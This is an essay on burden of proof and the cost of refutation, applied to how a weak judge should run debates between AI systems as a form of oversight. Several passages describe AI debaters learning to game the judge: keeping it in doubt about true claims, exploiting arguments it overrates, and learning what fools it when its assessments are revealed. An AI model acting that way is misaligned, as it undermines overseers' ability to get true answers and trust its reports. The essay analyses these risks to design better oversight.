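# Burden of proof and the cost of refutation: what argumentation theory offers the judge of an AI debate

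## What it costs to assert, to doubt and to refute

In argumentation theory, the burden of proof is the obligation to support a claim when someone challenges it, or lose the point. Lawyers have elaborate rules about it, but it also arises in any conversation where one person asks another for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) includes that request in its definition of argumentation, which starts only when someone asks for support for a claim or the speaker foresees that the claim will need it.

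The two sides of an argument seldom spend the same amount of time and effort. Showing that a claim is false often takes far more work than making it, a difference called the refutation asymmetry. Its popular form is Brandolini's law, that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. This is an observation, not a measured law, and *Slopaganda* (2025) recounts that it began as a facetious tweet. There are exceptions, since a mathematician can sometimes refute in minutes a proof that took its author years. Anyone who judges a debate or writes its rules therefore needs to know what makes refutation laborious and which side has to do the extra work. Since 2018, that has included researchers who want AI systems to argue in front of a human judge.

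Argumentation theorists were late to study the costs of arguing. In *Why argue?*, Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2010) criticised this neglect and listed the costs as time, physical and mental effort, social exposure and lost opportunities to do something else. These costs grow as an argument continues, while the benefit of persuading someone usually stays the same, so a long enough argument leaves even the winner worse off. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making it too costly to show that he is wrong.

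### What each move obliges its maker to do

*The burden of criticism*, by the philosophers van Laar and Krabbe (2011), describes a disagreement about a test-tube. Bruce says that there is no living organism in it. This assertion makes him the proponent, the party who defends a claim. Wilma, who doubts it, is the opponent. Bruce does not have to argue for his claim until Wilma challenges it. Then he must give a reason or take the claim back.

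Her easiest reply is a pure challenge, a bare "why?" that gives no reason for the doubt. Bruce answers that the tube contains no phosphorus. She asks whether he is sure, and he has to give another argument. Under the rules that van Laar and Krabbe propose, she normally does not have to argue for anything in return, although she must explain herself if she questions something they had both been taking for granted. She could be more helpful by making a "bound challenge", asking whether he is sure given that arsenic might be replacing phosphorus. She still has nothing to prove, because she has not claimed that it does, but Bruce now knows what he has to rule out.

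A judge is likely to misread denials, because the same words can carry two meanings. With a weak denial ("I don't think so"), Wilma predicts that Bruce will fail to convince her. He may ask why she expects that, but she has not said that the tube contains life and does not have to show it. With a strong denial ("You're wrong, there is life in there"), she makes a claim of her own and must defend it if Bruce asks. If she adds a counterargument, saying that the tube contains life because she put in microbes that can live on arsenic, she must also defend the claim about the microbes if Bruce challenges it.

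Van Laar and Krabbe hold that someone who merely challenges a claim does not commit herself to its negation. So if Wilma only says "I don't think so" to Bruce's claim, it is out of order for him to demand that she prove the negation. A judge who takes her to mean "the opposite is true" gives her a burden of proof that she never took on.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi note that in most company people take others at their word by default, and a sceptic who asks "why?" without giving a reason for doubting looks rude or opinionated. That probably keeps a good deal of idle doubt out of ordinary conversation. An AI debater has no social standing to lose, so it will be penalised for such a challenge only if the rules of the debate include a penalty.

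### One burden or two

Wilma's choice of move also determines how many burdens of proof the judge has to track. In an unmixed dispute, only one side has made a claim, so only that side has anything to prove. In a mixed dispute, both sides have made claims, and each bears the burden of proof for its own. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001) explain this distinction in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*. Their *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (2002) gives an everyday example. A woman looking at a broken vase tells a man that he dropped it. He denies it, and she tells him to convince her. Both have made a claim, so both have something to defend, and the accuser has only tried to make him go first.

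The two kinds of dispute end differently when nobody can prove their claim. Suppose Bruce cannot show that his phosphorus test works, and Wilma cannot show that her microbes survived. If she had only asked "why?", Bruce would lose the point. But she also made a claim, and her failure to prove that there is life in the tube doesn't prove that the tube is sterile. The judge has two unproved claims and needs a further rule to name a winner.

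Theorists also disagree about how much a single burden covers. The informal logician Ralph Johnson held that a proponent must deal with rival positions as part of his own burden. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser require him to answer only the objections that somebody raises. Their rule seems more workable for a judge with limited time, since under Johnson's a proponent could hardly be sure that he had finished. But it leaves all the work of finding objections to the opponent.

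### Ten claims in a minute

In a hypothetical debate, the proponent makes ten claims, each taking six seconds. The opponent needs five minutes to disprove any one of them, but only three seconds to ask "why?". The proponent needs four minutes to support a claim properly.

| Rule the judge applies | Proponent's time | Opponent's time |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim stands until the opponent disproves it | 1 minute | 50 minutes |
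| Each claim falls unless the proponent supports it on request | 41 minutes | 30 seconds |
| All ten fall if the opponent disproves one, and she knows which one is false | 1 minute | 5 minutes |

The claims are the same in every row, but refuting them takes much more work when the opponent must show that they are false than when she only has to ask for support.

Requiring the proponent to support every claim on request stops a liar who has no support for his ten claims, because he can't fill the forty minutes. But an honest proponent has to fill them too. He needs four minutes to answer each three-second doubt, a ratio of eighty to one, which is worse than the fifty to one the opponent faced when she had to disprove each six-second claim. A hostile opponent can flood a debate with "why?" just as a liar can flood it with assertions. So the judge needs to know which rule to apply to which claim,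 and whether that rule still works when the debaters are AI systems and the judge is weaker than they are.

Refuting a claim takes time, and it also treats the claim as worth discussing. Plantin's *Paradoxes of argumentation*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, observes that the proponent is weak because he bears the burden of proof and strong because he creates the question. The historian Pierre Vidal-Naquet hesitated for a long time before answering Holocaust deniers, partly because a reply might suggest that two schools of history were having a real debate. A weak refutation is worse than none, because audiences readily take a failed attack on a claim as a sign that the claim is sound.

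### Where the cost comes from

The fifty minutes in the table result from a rule about who carries the burden of proof, so a judge can eliminate them by changing the rule. Speakers can also introduce such a rule without saying so. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of slanted writing, describes how someone who has made a claim that took little effort to make can act as though his part were done and leave it to others to disprove him. If nobody objects, the burden has moved without any argument for moving it.

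The effort needed to prove or refute a claim also depends on what the claim is about. Proving that something happened takes only one instance, so it can be much easier than proving that it didn't. Suppose the proponent says that somebody in an office of two hundred people leaked a memo. He can prove it by identifying one leaker, but an opponent who wants to show that nobody there leaked it has to clear all two hundred. She faces this work even if the proponent is honest.

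Questions can also take much less effort to ask than to answer. "Why did the ministry bury the report?" takes three seconds to ask. It presupposes that a report existed and that the ministry suppressed it, and anyone who answers "to avoid embarrassment" or even "for no particular reason" has accepted both. To avoid that, the person answering has to deal with each assumption separately, which takes much longer and tends to sound evasive.

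An opponent also has to find the flaw. She may be quite sure that a conclusion is false and still not know which step is wrong. If an argument has ten steps, one of them wrong, and each takes five minutes to check, checking them in random order will take her 5.5 checks on average, or 27.5 minutes, compared with five minutes if she knows where to look. Long arguments can take much longer, and in an obfuscated argument neither debater can locate the error at all.

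It helps to distinguish these sources of effort because a remedy for one may not reduce another. Putting the burden on the proponent deals with the stealthy shift, so the opponent doesn't have to clear two hundred people before the proponent has named anyone. But it doesn't make a flawed step easier to find. If the judge orders the proponent to support his claim, he can reply with an argument of forty steps, and the opponent must again search for the bad one.

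### Debate between AI systems

AI debate is a way to supervise AI systems when a person cannot check their answers directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A weaker judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

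In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They follow a single line of objections until one debater has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, instead of listing everything there is to say about the two places.

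The proposal rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is the reverse of the refutation asymmetry. They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Their main reason for hoping it does is decomposition, which splits a claim into sub-claims that together should support it.

In a small version of the prime-counting example, Alice says that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. The judge cannot count them all, but can add, and can test one number. Alice's extra prime is 91. She has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and she gives 15 for the numbers up to 50 and 11 for the rest. Bob points to the upper half, where the true figure is 10. Alice splits that half again, and Bob again points to the part with the false count. After six splits they are down to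 the number 91, and the judge finds that it is 7 times 13. For a range up to a million, the same procedure takes about twenty splits.

Bob made Alice commit to smaller and smaller claims until one was small enough for the judge to check, so he never had to take the judge through the whole count. Beth Barnes, who ran experiments in which people played the debaters, described the general pattern to the podcast host Daniel Filan as a tree of sub-claims. One debater has the tree in mind, and the other goes down it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If the leaf they reach is sound, the judge can trust the whole tree, provided that the critic was competent and really trying. Bob could steer towards 91 only because he could count primes himself. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) similarly describes debate as a way of reducing a hard question to disagreements that a limited judge can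 resolve.

It is not clear how much weaker judges gain from this in practice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments with debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the human judges, but the results were mixed when language models judged. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85 to 79 per cent, though the drop could be chance (p = .068).

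*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines a debate protocol as the rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. These rules determine which side has to do the work of refutation. In competitive debating between people, a side loses marks for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered, so the opponent of the ten claims would need the full fifty minutes. Irving and colleagues instead want the judge to treat one flaw in one argument as enough to defeat the side that made it, however many arguments that side gave. The opponent would then need only five minutes once she knew where the flaw was.

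They chose this rule because it lets a short debate stand in for a very large tree of arguments, but they admit that human judges may find it unnatural. The rule also fits badly when a case adds up many weak pieces of evidence, since refuting one piece may leave most of the case intact. For such cases they would require debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated it.

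## Deciding which side must prove its claim

The best-known rule for allocating the burden of proof is that whoever asserts something must prove it. Under this rule, Bruce owed Wilma a reason for his claim about the test-tube, but she owed him none for asking. *Burdens of Proposing* (Godden and Wells, 2022) argues that in every kind of discussion, people take on this burden by taking a stand on a point. The paper notes that in one standard model of discussion, a proponent may not answer "why?" with "why not?", because he could then avoid justifying his claim.

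*On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations* (Bodlović, 2020) finds that if the slogan "whoever asserts must prove" is meant to burden only one side, "asserts" can mean at least three things: speaking first, saying something controversial, or affirming something rather than denying it. Suppose Ann opens a conversation by saying that vaccines do not cause autism, and Ben replies that they do. Ann must prove her claim if the burden falls on whoever spoke first, but Ben must prove his if it falls on whoever said something controversial or affirmed something.

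Taken literally, the rule requires both sides to prove their claims, because each made one. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser treat mixed disputes this way. This reading is also the easiest for a judge to apply, since it doesn't matter who spoke first or who phrased a claim negatively.

### Presumptions

Most people would still expect more from Ben than from Ann. A second rule explains why. Whoever departs from a presumption must prove their claim. Modern accounts of this rule usually start from the nineteenth-century churchman Richard Whately, as *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) does. For Whately, a presumption stands simply because it was there first, even if it isn't probable, until someone gives sufficient reason against it. He thought that existing institutions, prevailing opinions, people in possession of property and people accused of crimes all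 had a presumption in their favour.

Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, recalls Whately's warning to the side that does not have the burden of proof. If it forgets this advantage, it is like an army that could easily hold its fort but marches out to fight in the open and loses.

Presumptions save a lot of work, because nobody has to prove again that the Earth is round before discussing its climate. But Godden and Walton complain that Whately never explains why whatever is established should have the presumption in its favor. He relies on common sense to determine where the presumption lies. In his own example, a man who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but he can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is necessary. Each side then has a presumption in its favor, and the judge still doesn't know who has to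 prove what.

The logician Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that rules of presumption need an authority to set them, and that everyday argument has no such authority. In an AI debate, whoever writes the rules has that authority, but still needs a reason to choose one presumption over another.

Bodlović distinguishes two kinds of presumption. A cognitive presumption protects the most plausible claim, such as the claim that the Earth is a globe. A practical presumption protects the assumption that is safer to act on. In his example, Mark and Alice are deciding whether to go to a party. They would enjoy it unless John came, in which case he would ruin their evening. There is about an even chance that he will come, and they can't find out before their train leaves. They agree to act as though he will be there, because missing a good party is better than spending an evening with John. Neither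 has to believe that he is likely to come. What a challenger must provide may also depend on the kind of presumption.

A judge who grants a presumption should announce what will defeat it. Macagno (2010), in *Dialectical and Heuristic Arguments*, describes three strengths of legal presumption. The weakest lapses as soon as the other side denies the presumed fact. A stronger one lapses only when the other side produces evidence, and the strongest lapses only when the other side persuades whoever decides the facts. In California, for example, a court presumes that a person is dead if nobody has heard from him in five years. The other side might produce a letter he wrote three years ago, or show that he left to start a new life elsewhere. If the rules of a debate don't settle in advance what defeats a presumption, the debaters will spend their time arguing about it.

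### The cost of a mistake

Mark and Alice's reasoning leads to a third rule, that the side whose error would do more harm must prove its claim. Walton gives the example of Larry, who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. Larry should treat it as loaded, even though he has no evidence that it is. Safety is one of four things Walton lists that can set the burden of proof before a discussion starts, along with what each side is trying to prove, the rules of the discussion, and how plausible each side's claim is.

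This rule doesn't require an authority to decide what is established, and it explains some presumptions that plausibility doesn't. For example, a court can presume a defendant innocent without believing that most defendants are. But the rule works only when one mistake is clearly worse than the other. How the severity of each mistake affects the amount of proof required is a separate question.

### Where truth is the aim

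Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, think that philosophers and textbook writers accept unequal burdens far too freely, often by generalising from the law. They argue that an unequal burden is legitimate only if it helps the discussion achieve its aim. It can do so in law, formal debate and decisions about safety, where the main aim is not truth. But where truth is the aim, requiring less evidence from one side usually makes the truth harder to find. They therefore conclude that in most enquiries everyone has the same burden.

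Their first case is formal debate. Under the guidelines of a debating association in Auckland, even a weak argument stands until the other team rebuts it, and adjudicators may not penalise a factual mistake unless the other team points it out. These rules are a reasonable way to test how well students notice and answer mistakes, but they would be an absurd way to find out whether an argument is sound.

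Dare and Kingsbury take a similar view of the law. A court that presumes innocence acts as if the defendant were innocent, without judging whether he is. New Zealand police once found marijuana in Chris Fowlie's pocket, but the judge dismissed the charge because the search had been unreasonable. A court concerned only with the truth would have considered the marijuana.

In the safety case, Tim hires a handyman to clear leaves from his upstairs gutters, but the handyman's ladder is too short, so Tim offers his own. If the handyman asks whether the ladder is safe, Tim has to show that it is. He has this burden because leaving the gutters dirty is much better than letting a man fall, not because he was the one who made an assertion.

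Dare and Kingsbury use stomach ulcers as an example of a case where truth should have come first. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess acid caused ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report evidence linking ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's report for its annual meeting, one of only eight rejections among 67 submissions. A double-blind trial in 1988 clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury attribute this to a misplaced burden of proof, because doctors treated the acid theory as the default and would give it up only for overwhelming evidence.

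They think supporters of a new theory have the same burden of proof as supporters of an old one. In their view, the new theory's supporters usually have more work to do because the old theory's supporters have already done theirs and can point to the results.

Dare and Kingsbury acknowledge that doctors had a reason to be cautious about changing the treatment for ulcers. Drugs that suppress acid healed about 95 per cent of ulcers within several weeks and were remarkably safe, while the early antibiotics had side effects. A heavier burden on the new theory may therefore have been legitimate. But it seems better to separate the question of what caused ulcers from the decision to prescribe antibiotics, since only the decision was partly a matter of safety. Marshall could have presented his report on the bacterium without putting any patient at risk.

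Dare and Kingsbury also allow a few exceptions in which an unequal burden helps to find the truth. The buyer of a used car has to find out what is wrong with it, even though the seller knows the car far better, because the seller has a motive to keep quiet and the buyer doesn't. Taxpayers have to prove what they earned because they control the records. Before copying either arrangement, a judge would have to know whether concealment or lack of access is the bigger obstacle.

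### Having evidence and presenting it

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, think that "burden of proof" covers two different duties. They accept that unequal burdens of one kind seldom help people looking for the truth, but deny this of the other kind.

The first, which they call an attitudinal burden, is the duty to have enough evidence for what one believes. Here they agree with Dare and Kingsbury. If someone only wants to know whether a claim is true, any evidence that raises its probability lowers the probability of its negation by the same amount, so neither can require stronger evidence than the other. The duty becomes unequal only when something besides the truth of the claim is at stake. The man who borrows the ladder needs good evidence that it is safe before he climbs it, but he can stay on the ground without any evidence that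 it is dangerous.

The second burden is dialectical, the duty to present evidence in a discussion. Aijaz and colleagues hold that this duty is often unequal even when everyone wants only the truth, because nobody has time to examine every claim. If a stranger says that his name is Chris, anyone who doubts it should say why. If somebody says that historians invented the Crimean War, he should give the evidence. And if one person already has the relevant documents, it is quicker for her to produce them than for the others to search.

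Part of the disagreement is over words. Dare and Kingsbury let an established theory rely on evidence its supporters have already gathered, which grants much of what Aijaz and colleagues want. But the distinction is useful to a judge, because a presumption can determine who has to speak next without determining what the judge should believe at the end. The gastroenterologists could fairly have asked Marshall to present his evidence before they defended the acid theory, but that gave them no reason to keep his report off the programme or to discount it once they had heard it.

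The distinction is harder to use when the judge is weaker than the debaters. The judge has to decide which claims are too plausible to need support, and a judge who knows little about the subject will often get this wrong. A story discussed by Aijaz and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. A man told the pianist Edward Steuermann that he had written an essay to show why nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann replied that he did so himself, and the man called him a liar. Onlookers could reasonably have believed Steuermann, but if there had been a piano in the room, he could have settled the matter by playing. When evidence is that easy to produce, a judge can ask for it without first deciding whether the doubt is reasonable.

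### Arguments that stand until someone rebuts them

The Auckland rule has the side effect of rewarding a team for making many weak points, which matters more when the debaters are machines that can produce arguments very quickly. Suppose each team has eight minutes. Making a point takes ten seconds, rebutting it takes one minute, asking for support takes three seconds and providing it takes two minutes. One team makes either twelve or eighteen points, and its rivals spend as much time as they need replying.

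| Rule the judge applies | Points left standing out of 12 | Points left standing out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| A point stands until the rivals rebut it | 4 | 10 |
| A point falls unless the team supports it on request | 3 at most | 2 at most |

Under the first rule, the rivals have time to rebut eight points, but then have none left for a case of their own. The team can make six extra points in one more minute, and all six survive because the rivals have no time to rebut them. Under the second rule, that minute comes out of the time the team has to support its points, so fewer points survive if it makes more of them. The team would do just as well by making three points and supporting them properly.

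The second rule is "whoever asserts must prove". In this form, it applies only when a rival asks for proof, so a point that the rivals overlook stands. A judge can prevent this by giving no weight to a disputable point that nobody has supported, even if nobody challenged it. The same should apply to rebuttals, since a rival who says that a statistic is out of date is also making a claim and may have to support it.

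Silence is poor evidence of agreement. Whately warned in *Elements of Rhetoric* that careless reasoners, and artful ones, treat a point somebody has set aside for the moment as one he has given up. His remedy was to say repeatedly that one was not conceding it, but that doesn't help a debater who has eighteen points to answer. Walton has proposed a milder rule, which Macagno sets out. If one side puts forward a presumption and the other has a chance to reject it but doesn't, both are committed to it for the time being. Either may overturn it later with a good reason. That seems fair when the propositions come one at a time, but a debater who hears eighteen in three minutes hardly has a real chance to reject them.

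The Auckland rule has some merit when the judge is weak, because a judge who cannot spot most errors depends on the opponent to find them anyway. But the judge should still count any error they do notice. If Alice lists 91 as a prime and Bob forgets to object, a judge who sees that 91 is 7 × 13 should mark the claim as false.

### Signs of a misplaced burden

When Donald Trump alleged voter fraud in 2016 and a journalist challenged him, he complained that the journalist had no evidence that fraud hadn't happened. Bodlović reads this as an attempt to put the whole burden of proof on the other side. Philosophers do this too, and Dare and Kingsbury quote an example from a dialogue by George Berkeley. Hylas, who believes in matter, admits that he has no good reason for his belief but says he will keep it until someone gives him reasons against it. His critic answers that whoever affirms something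 should prove it.

If each debater is demanding proof from the other, the rules have probably failed to settle who must prove what. In *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), Walton and Macagno stress that the two sides should agree at the outset what each has to prove, because otherwise they can keep shifting the burden to each other indefinitely. When this happens, a judge can list each debater's claims and ask that debater to support them.

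Another warning sign is that verdicts depend on the order of speaking. Dare and Kingsbury cite experiments by Jeremy Bailenson in which people tended to put the burden of proof on whoever started the argument. A judge with this habit will be harder on the first speaker whatever the question. Suppose the judge hears debates on 100 questions twice, with the same two answers but the speakers in the opposite order. The answer labelled A wins 35 times when its defender speaks first and 60 times when its defender speaks second, so the verdict changed with the order on at least 25 questions. The cause might be a misplaced burden or the advantage of having the last word. Giving the first speaker a closing reply would help to distinguish these two causes.

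### Two forms of AI debate

Most models of dialogue have two parties, each trying to convince the other, but an AI debate also has a judge. Walton and Macagno discuss a three-party example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in his property, and B is against it. M will invest only if he learns that it will be profitable. If M stays in doubt, he keeps his money and B wins, perhaps without saying a word. Wigmore called A's burden the risk of nonpersuasion, because A loses if the judge, M, remains undecided.

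That risk differs between the two common forms of AI debate. In one, each debater defends a different answer, as when Alice recommended Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommended Bali. This is a mixed dispute, so the judge may find both answers unsupported, but the game that Irving and colleagues proposed must have a winner. Splitting the reward equally would at least avoid favouring whichever answer the judge started with.

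Walton describes another way to handle unequal starting points. On a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, the audience voted before and after hearing the speakers, and whoever moved more votes won. This gives the defender of an unpopular view a fair chance to win, but it would be a bad rule for training AI debaters. If a judge starts out 90 per cent confident of the right answer, the debater defending it can gain at most ten percentage points, while the debater defending the wrong answer can gain ninety.

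In the other form of AI debate, one system defends an answer and the other only doubts it. The defender carries the whole burden of proof, so the answer fails if the judge remains unconvinced. The judge should record the answer as "not shown" rather than "false", because the doubter has not argued that it is false.

The defender in this form resembles both the taxpayer and the seller of the used car. An AI system that has read a program of 10,000 lines knows far more about it than the judge does and may have a motive to hide what it found, so it makes sense to require evidence from that system. But a judge who can't inspect the program is like a buyer who knows nothing about engines, who is usually advised to bring a mechanic. The second AI system can do that job if it can find faults and gains something by reporting them.

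### Truth-seeking or safety

Whether the burden should be equal depends on what the debate is for. In training, a developer rewards the debater that wins, so both systems learn to do whatever wins. The developer wants true answers to win, which makes this mainly a truth-seeking setting, and a lopsided burden can do lasting damage. Suppose a defender and a doubter debate 1,000 claims, half of them true. The defender proves 300 of the 500 true claims and none of the false ones. The doubter wins the other 700 debates and is rewarded for defeating a true claim in 200 of them. It can win those 200 without saying anything false, just by keeping the judge in doubt, so training will teach it to do that. Giving both debaters an answer to defend, with an equal burden, removes this particular incentive.

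Checking an AI system's work before anybody relies on it is closer to the ladder case. If the system says the program it wrote contains no hidden way in for an attacker, the burden should fall on whoever says the program is safe to run. If the debate ends in doubt, nobody runs it. The judge doesn't have to conclude that the program is dangerous, just as the man who stays off the ladder doesn't have to believe it will break. A debater's burden also depends on how far it commits itself. Godden and Wells distinguish proposing an action (putting it forward for consideration) from recommending it. Someone who proposes an action need only show that it is possible and permissible, while someone who recommends it must show that it ought to be done.

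When a single debate serves both purposes, it helps to keep the two verdicts separate, as it would have in the ulcer case. The judge might find that the program is probably safe but that nobody should run it yet. If the developer trains the debaters only on the second verdict, the debater arguing that programs are dangerous will earn a reward for every safe program its rival couldn't prove safe.

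The rule that the burden falls on the side whose claim would do more harm if wrongly accepted also gives no clear answer when either error could do harm. If the program repairs a fault in a hospital's equipment, not using the program could injure patients too. The judge then has to compare the two harms before deciding which side must prove its claim.

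## Setting how much proof is enough

A judge who knows which side must prove a claim still has to decide how strong the proof needs to be and when to check it. Lawyers use "burden of proof" for several duties that arise at different times. Prakken and Sartor distinguish three of them in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*.

The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point. The evidence need only be good enough for reasonable people to disagree about the point, but a party who offers less loses it at once. The burden of persuasion is what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion, the risk of losing if the decision-maker is still in doubt at the end. The tactical burden falls on whichever party would probably lose if the dispute ended now, and no rule assigns it.

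### A dispute, move by move

Prakken and Sartor use the example of a murder trial. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused killed the victim and meant to. It must also disprove self-defence, but only once the defence has offered some evidence for it.

| Move | Who would lose if the trial stopped here |
|---|---|
| Nobody has offered any evidence yet | Prosecution |
| The prosecution proves the killing and the intent | Defence |
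| A defence witness says that the victim threatened the accused with a knife | Prosecution |
| A prosecution witness says that the accused had time to run away | Defence |
| The defence shows that the prosecution's witness is a friend of the victim | Prosecution |

This assumes that the testimony about running away would remove any reasonable doubt if the jury trusted the witness. The tactical burden changes sides with every move, while the burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution. The defence meets its burden of production by calling the witness who mentions the knife. If the judge had found that evidence too weak, the defence would have lost on self-defence without the jury considering it.

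A judge can work out who is ahead by starting from the latest arguments and going backwards. An argument stands if nobody has argued against it, or if every argument against it has fallen. It falls if any argument against it stands. Nobody has answered the point about the friendship, so the testimony about running away falls. The evidence about the knife therefore stands, and so does the doubt about murder.

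In a criminal trial, the accused only has to raise a doubt, which the prosecution must then remove. Civil courts sometimes require the person raising a defence to prove it. A woman who says she was insane when she accepted a contract must persuade the court of this, and she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If she instead denies accepting the contract, she only needs to cast enough doubt on the other side's witnesses, because the other side has to prove that she accepted it.

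An opponent who falls behind in a debate will probably lose unless she responds, but this tactical burden doesn't require her to prove the proponent's claim false.

In an AI debate, a burden of production would do little to limit how many claims a debater makes, because a language model can attach a plausible reason to almost any claim. Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, consider a similar objection, that even a worthless argument could meet this burden. They answer that the other side can defeat such an argument later by questioning it or attacking its premises, which is true but puts the work of refutation back on the opponent.

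Gordon and Walton also point out that a court doesn't reveal its assessment while the parties are still arguing, so the parties have to guess who is ahead. The designer of an AI debate could have the judge announce its assessment after each move. That would save time, because a debater who was ahead could stop, but it would also show a dishonest debater which arguments fool the judge.

### Standards of proof in the Carneades model

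Carneades is a computer model of argument. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) define three standards of proof for it in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*. An argument counts only if all its premises hold. A claim meets the "scintilla of evidence" standard if at least one such argument supports it. It meets "best argument" if an argument for it takes priority over every argument against it. The strictest standard, "dialectical validity", requires at least one argument for the claim and none against it. Gordon and colleagues don't claim that these match the standards courts use.

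Gordon and Walton's later version is closer to the law. The audience gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1, and the rules of the dialogue set the thresholds. Suppose a proponent claims that a software update has fixed a faulty hospital pump. He offers test results, which the judge weights at 0.8, and an engineer's opinion, weighted at 0.5. The opponent produces a log showing that the pump gave a wrong dose after the update, weighted at 0.3.

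| Standard | What it requires | Result for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument for the claim | Met |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The strongest argument for the claim outweighs the strongest against it | Met, 0.8 against 0.3 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance, with the strongest argument for the claim above a set weight (here 0.7) and ahead by more than a set margin (here 0.4) | Met, 0.8 and ahead by 0.5 |
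| Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence, with the strongest argument against the claim below a set weight (here 0.2) | Not met, because the log weighs 0.3 |

Under the 2007 definitions, the claim would meet "best argument" but not "dialectical validity". If the log turned out to come from another pump, it would no longer count against the claim, and the claim would meet every standard.

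The engineer's opinion made no difference, because only the strongest argument on each side counts. This rule partly protects against a debater who makes many weak points. Twenty arguments with a weight of 0.1 each would lose to the log, although their weights add up to 2. However, good evidence sometimes does add up. Gordon and Walton refuse to add weights because arguments are seldom independent of each other, and they let the audience judge how much several arguments are worth together.

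Two witnesses who agree are usually more convincing than one, but Prakken gives an example in which their agreement makes the case weaker. The witnesses belong to a group whose members are more likely to confirm each other's statements when the statements are false. A judge should be similarly careful when several copies of one AI model agree, since they may all be making the same mistake.

Carneades attaches a standard to each statement. Prakken and Sartor, in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, object that the law first decides who has the burden of proof and then applies the standard only to that side's claim. Suppose the prosecution's argument against self-defence weighs 0.7 and the defence's argument for it weighs 0.3. The prosecution has disproved self-defence by a preponderance of the evidence. But Prakken and Sartor's example requires a lead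 of more than 0.8 for proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the prosecution leads by only 0.4, so neither side has proved its claim. The accused then escapes conviction without having proved self-defence.

Prakken and Sartor also distinguish two outcomes when the side with the burden of proof fails to meet it. Usually its claim is merely unproved. But in Italian malpractice cases, a doctor has to prove that he was not negligent, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the court treats him as negligent. They call this an inverted burden. Whoever writes the rules of a debate should state which outcome applies.

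### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

Carneades leaves the thresholds to whoever writes the rules. One way to choose a threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. If the probability that a claim is true is p, accepting it risks a false acceptance with probability 1 − p, and rejecting it risks a false rejection with probability p. Accepting has the lower expected cost when

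(1 − p) × C(false acceptance) < p × C(false rejection).

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C(false acceptance) / [C(false acceptance) + C(false rejection)].

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives an equivalent rule for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If both mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, it is 0.5.

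Suppose that using a faulty pump does 9 units of harm and leaving a good one unused does 1. If the judge thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the update worked, accepting the claim has an expected harm of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, and rejecting it has an expected harm of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The hospital should leave the pump unused even though it probably works.

The judge may also be able to consult an expert. If the expert could settle the question at a loss of 0.5, consulting them would minimize expected loss whenever the probability that the claim is true is between 0.5 and about 0.94. The judge should accept the claim above that range and reject it below.

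At a given threshold, the ratio of false rejections to false acceptances depends on how the probabilities of the claims are distributed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and 1,000 claims each have a probability of 0.95. The judge will accept all of them, and about 50 will be false. There will be no false rejections, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean that the judge will make nine false rejections for every false acceptance. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest expected mistakes overall, so a higher one makes sense only if false acceptances are worse than false rejections.

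The formula is also reliable only if the judge's probabilities are accurate. If only 70 per cent of the claims that a judge rates at 0.92 are true, accepting them leads to an average loss of 2.7 per claim, while rejecting them would lead to an average loss of 0.7. A weak judge may well be this far off. Training can make the problem worse, because debaters may learn to use the kinds of arguments that the judge overrates. It would be safer to test the judge on questions with known answers and use the measured success rate instead of the judge's own figure.

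### How much evidence it takes

The threshold alone doesn't determine how much evidence a proponent needs to reach it. The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford defend a Bayesian theory of argument strength, in which an argument is strong if it should greatly change the probability of its conclusion. The calculation uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

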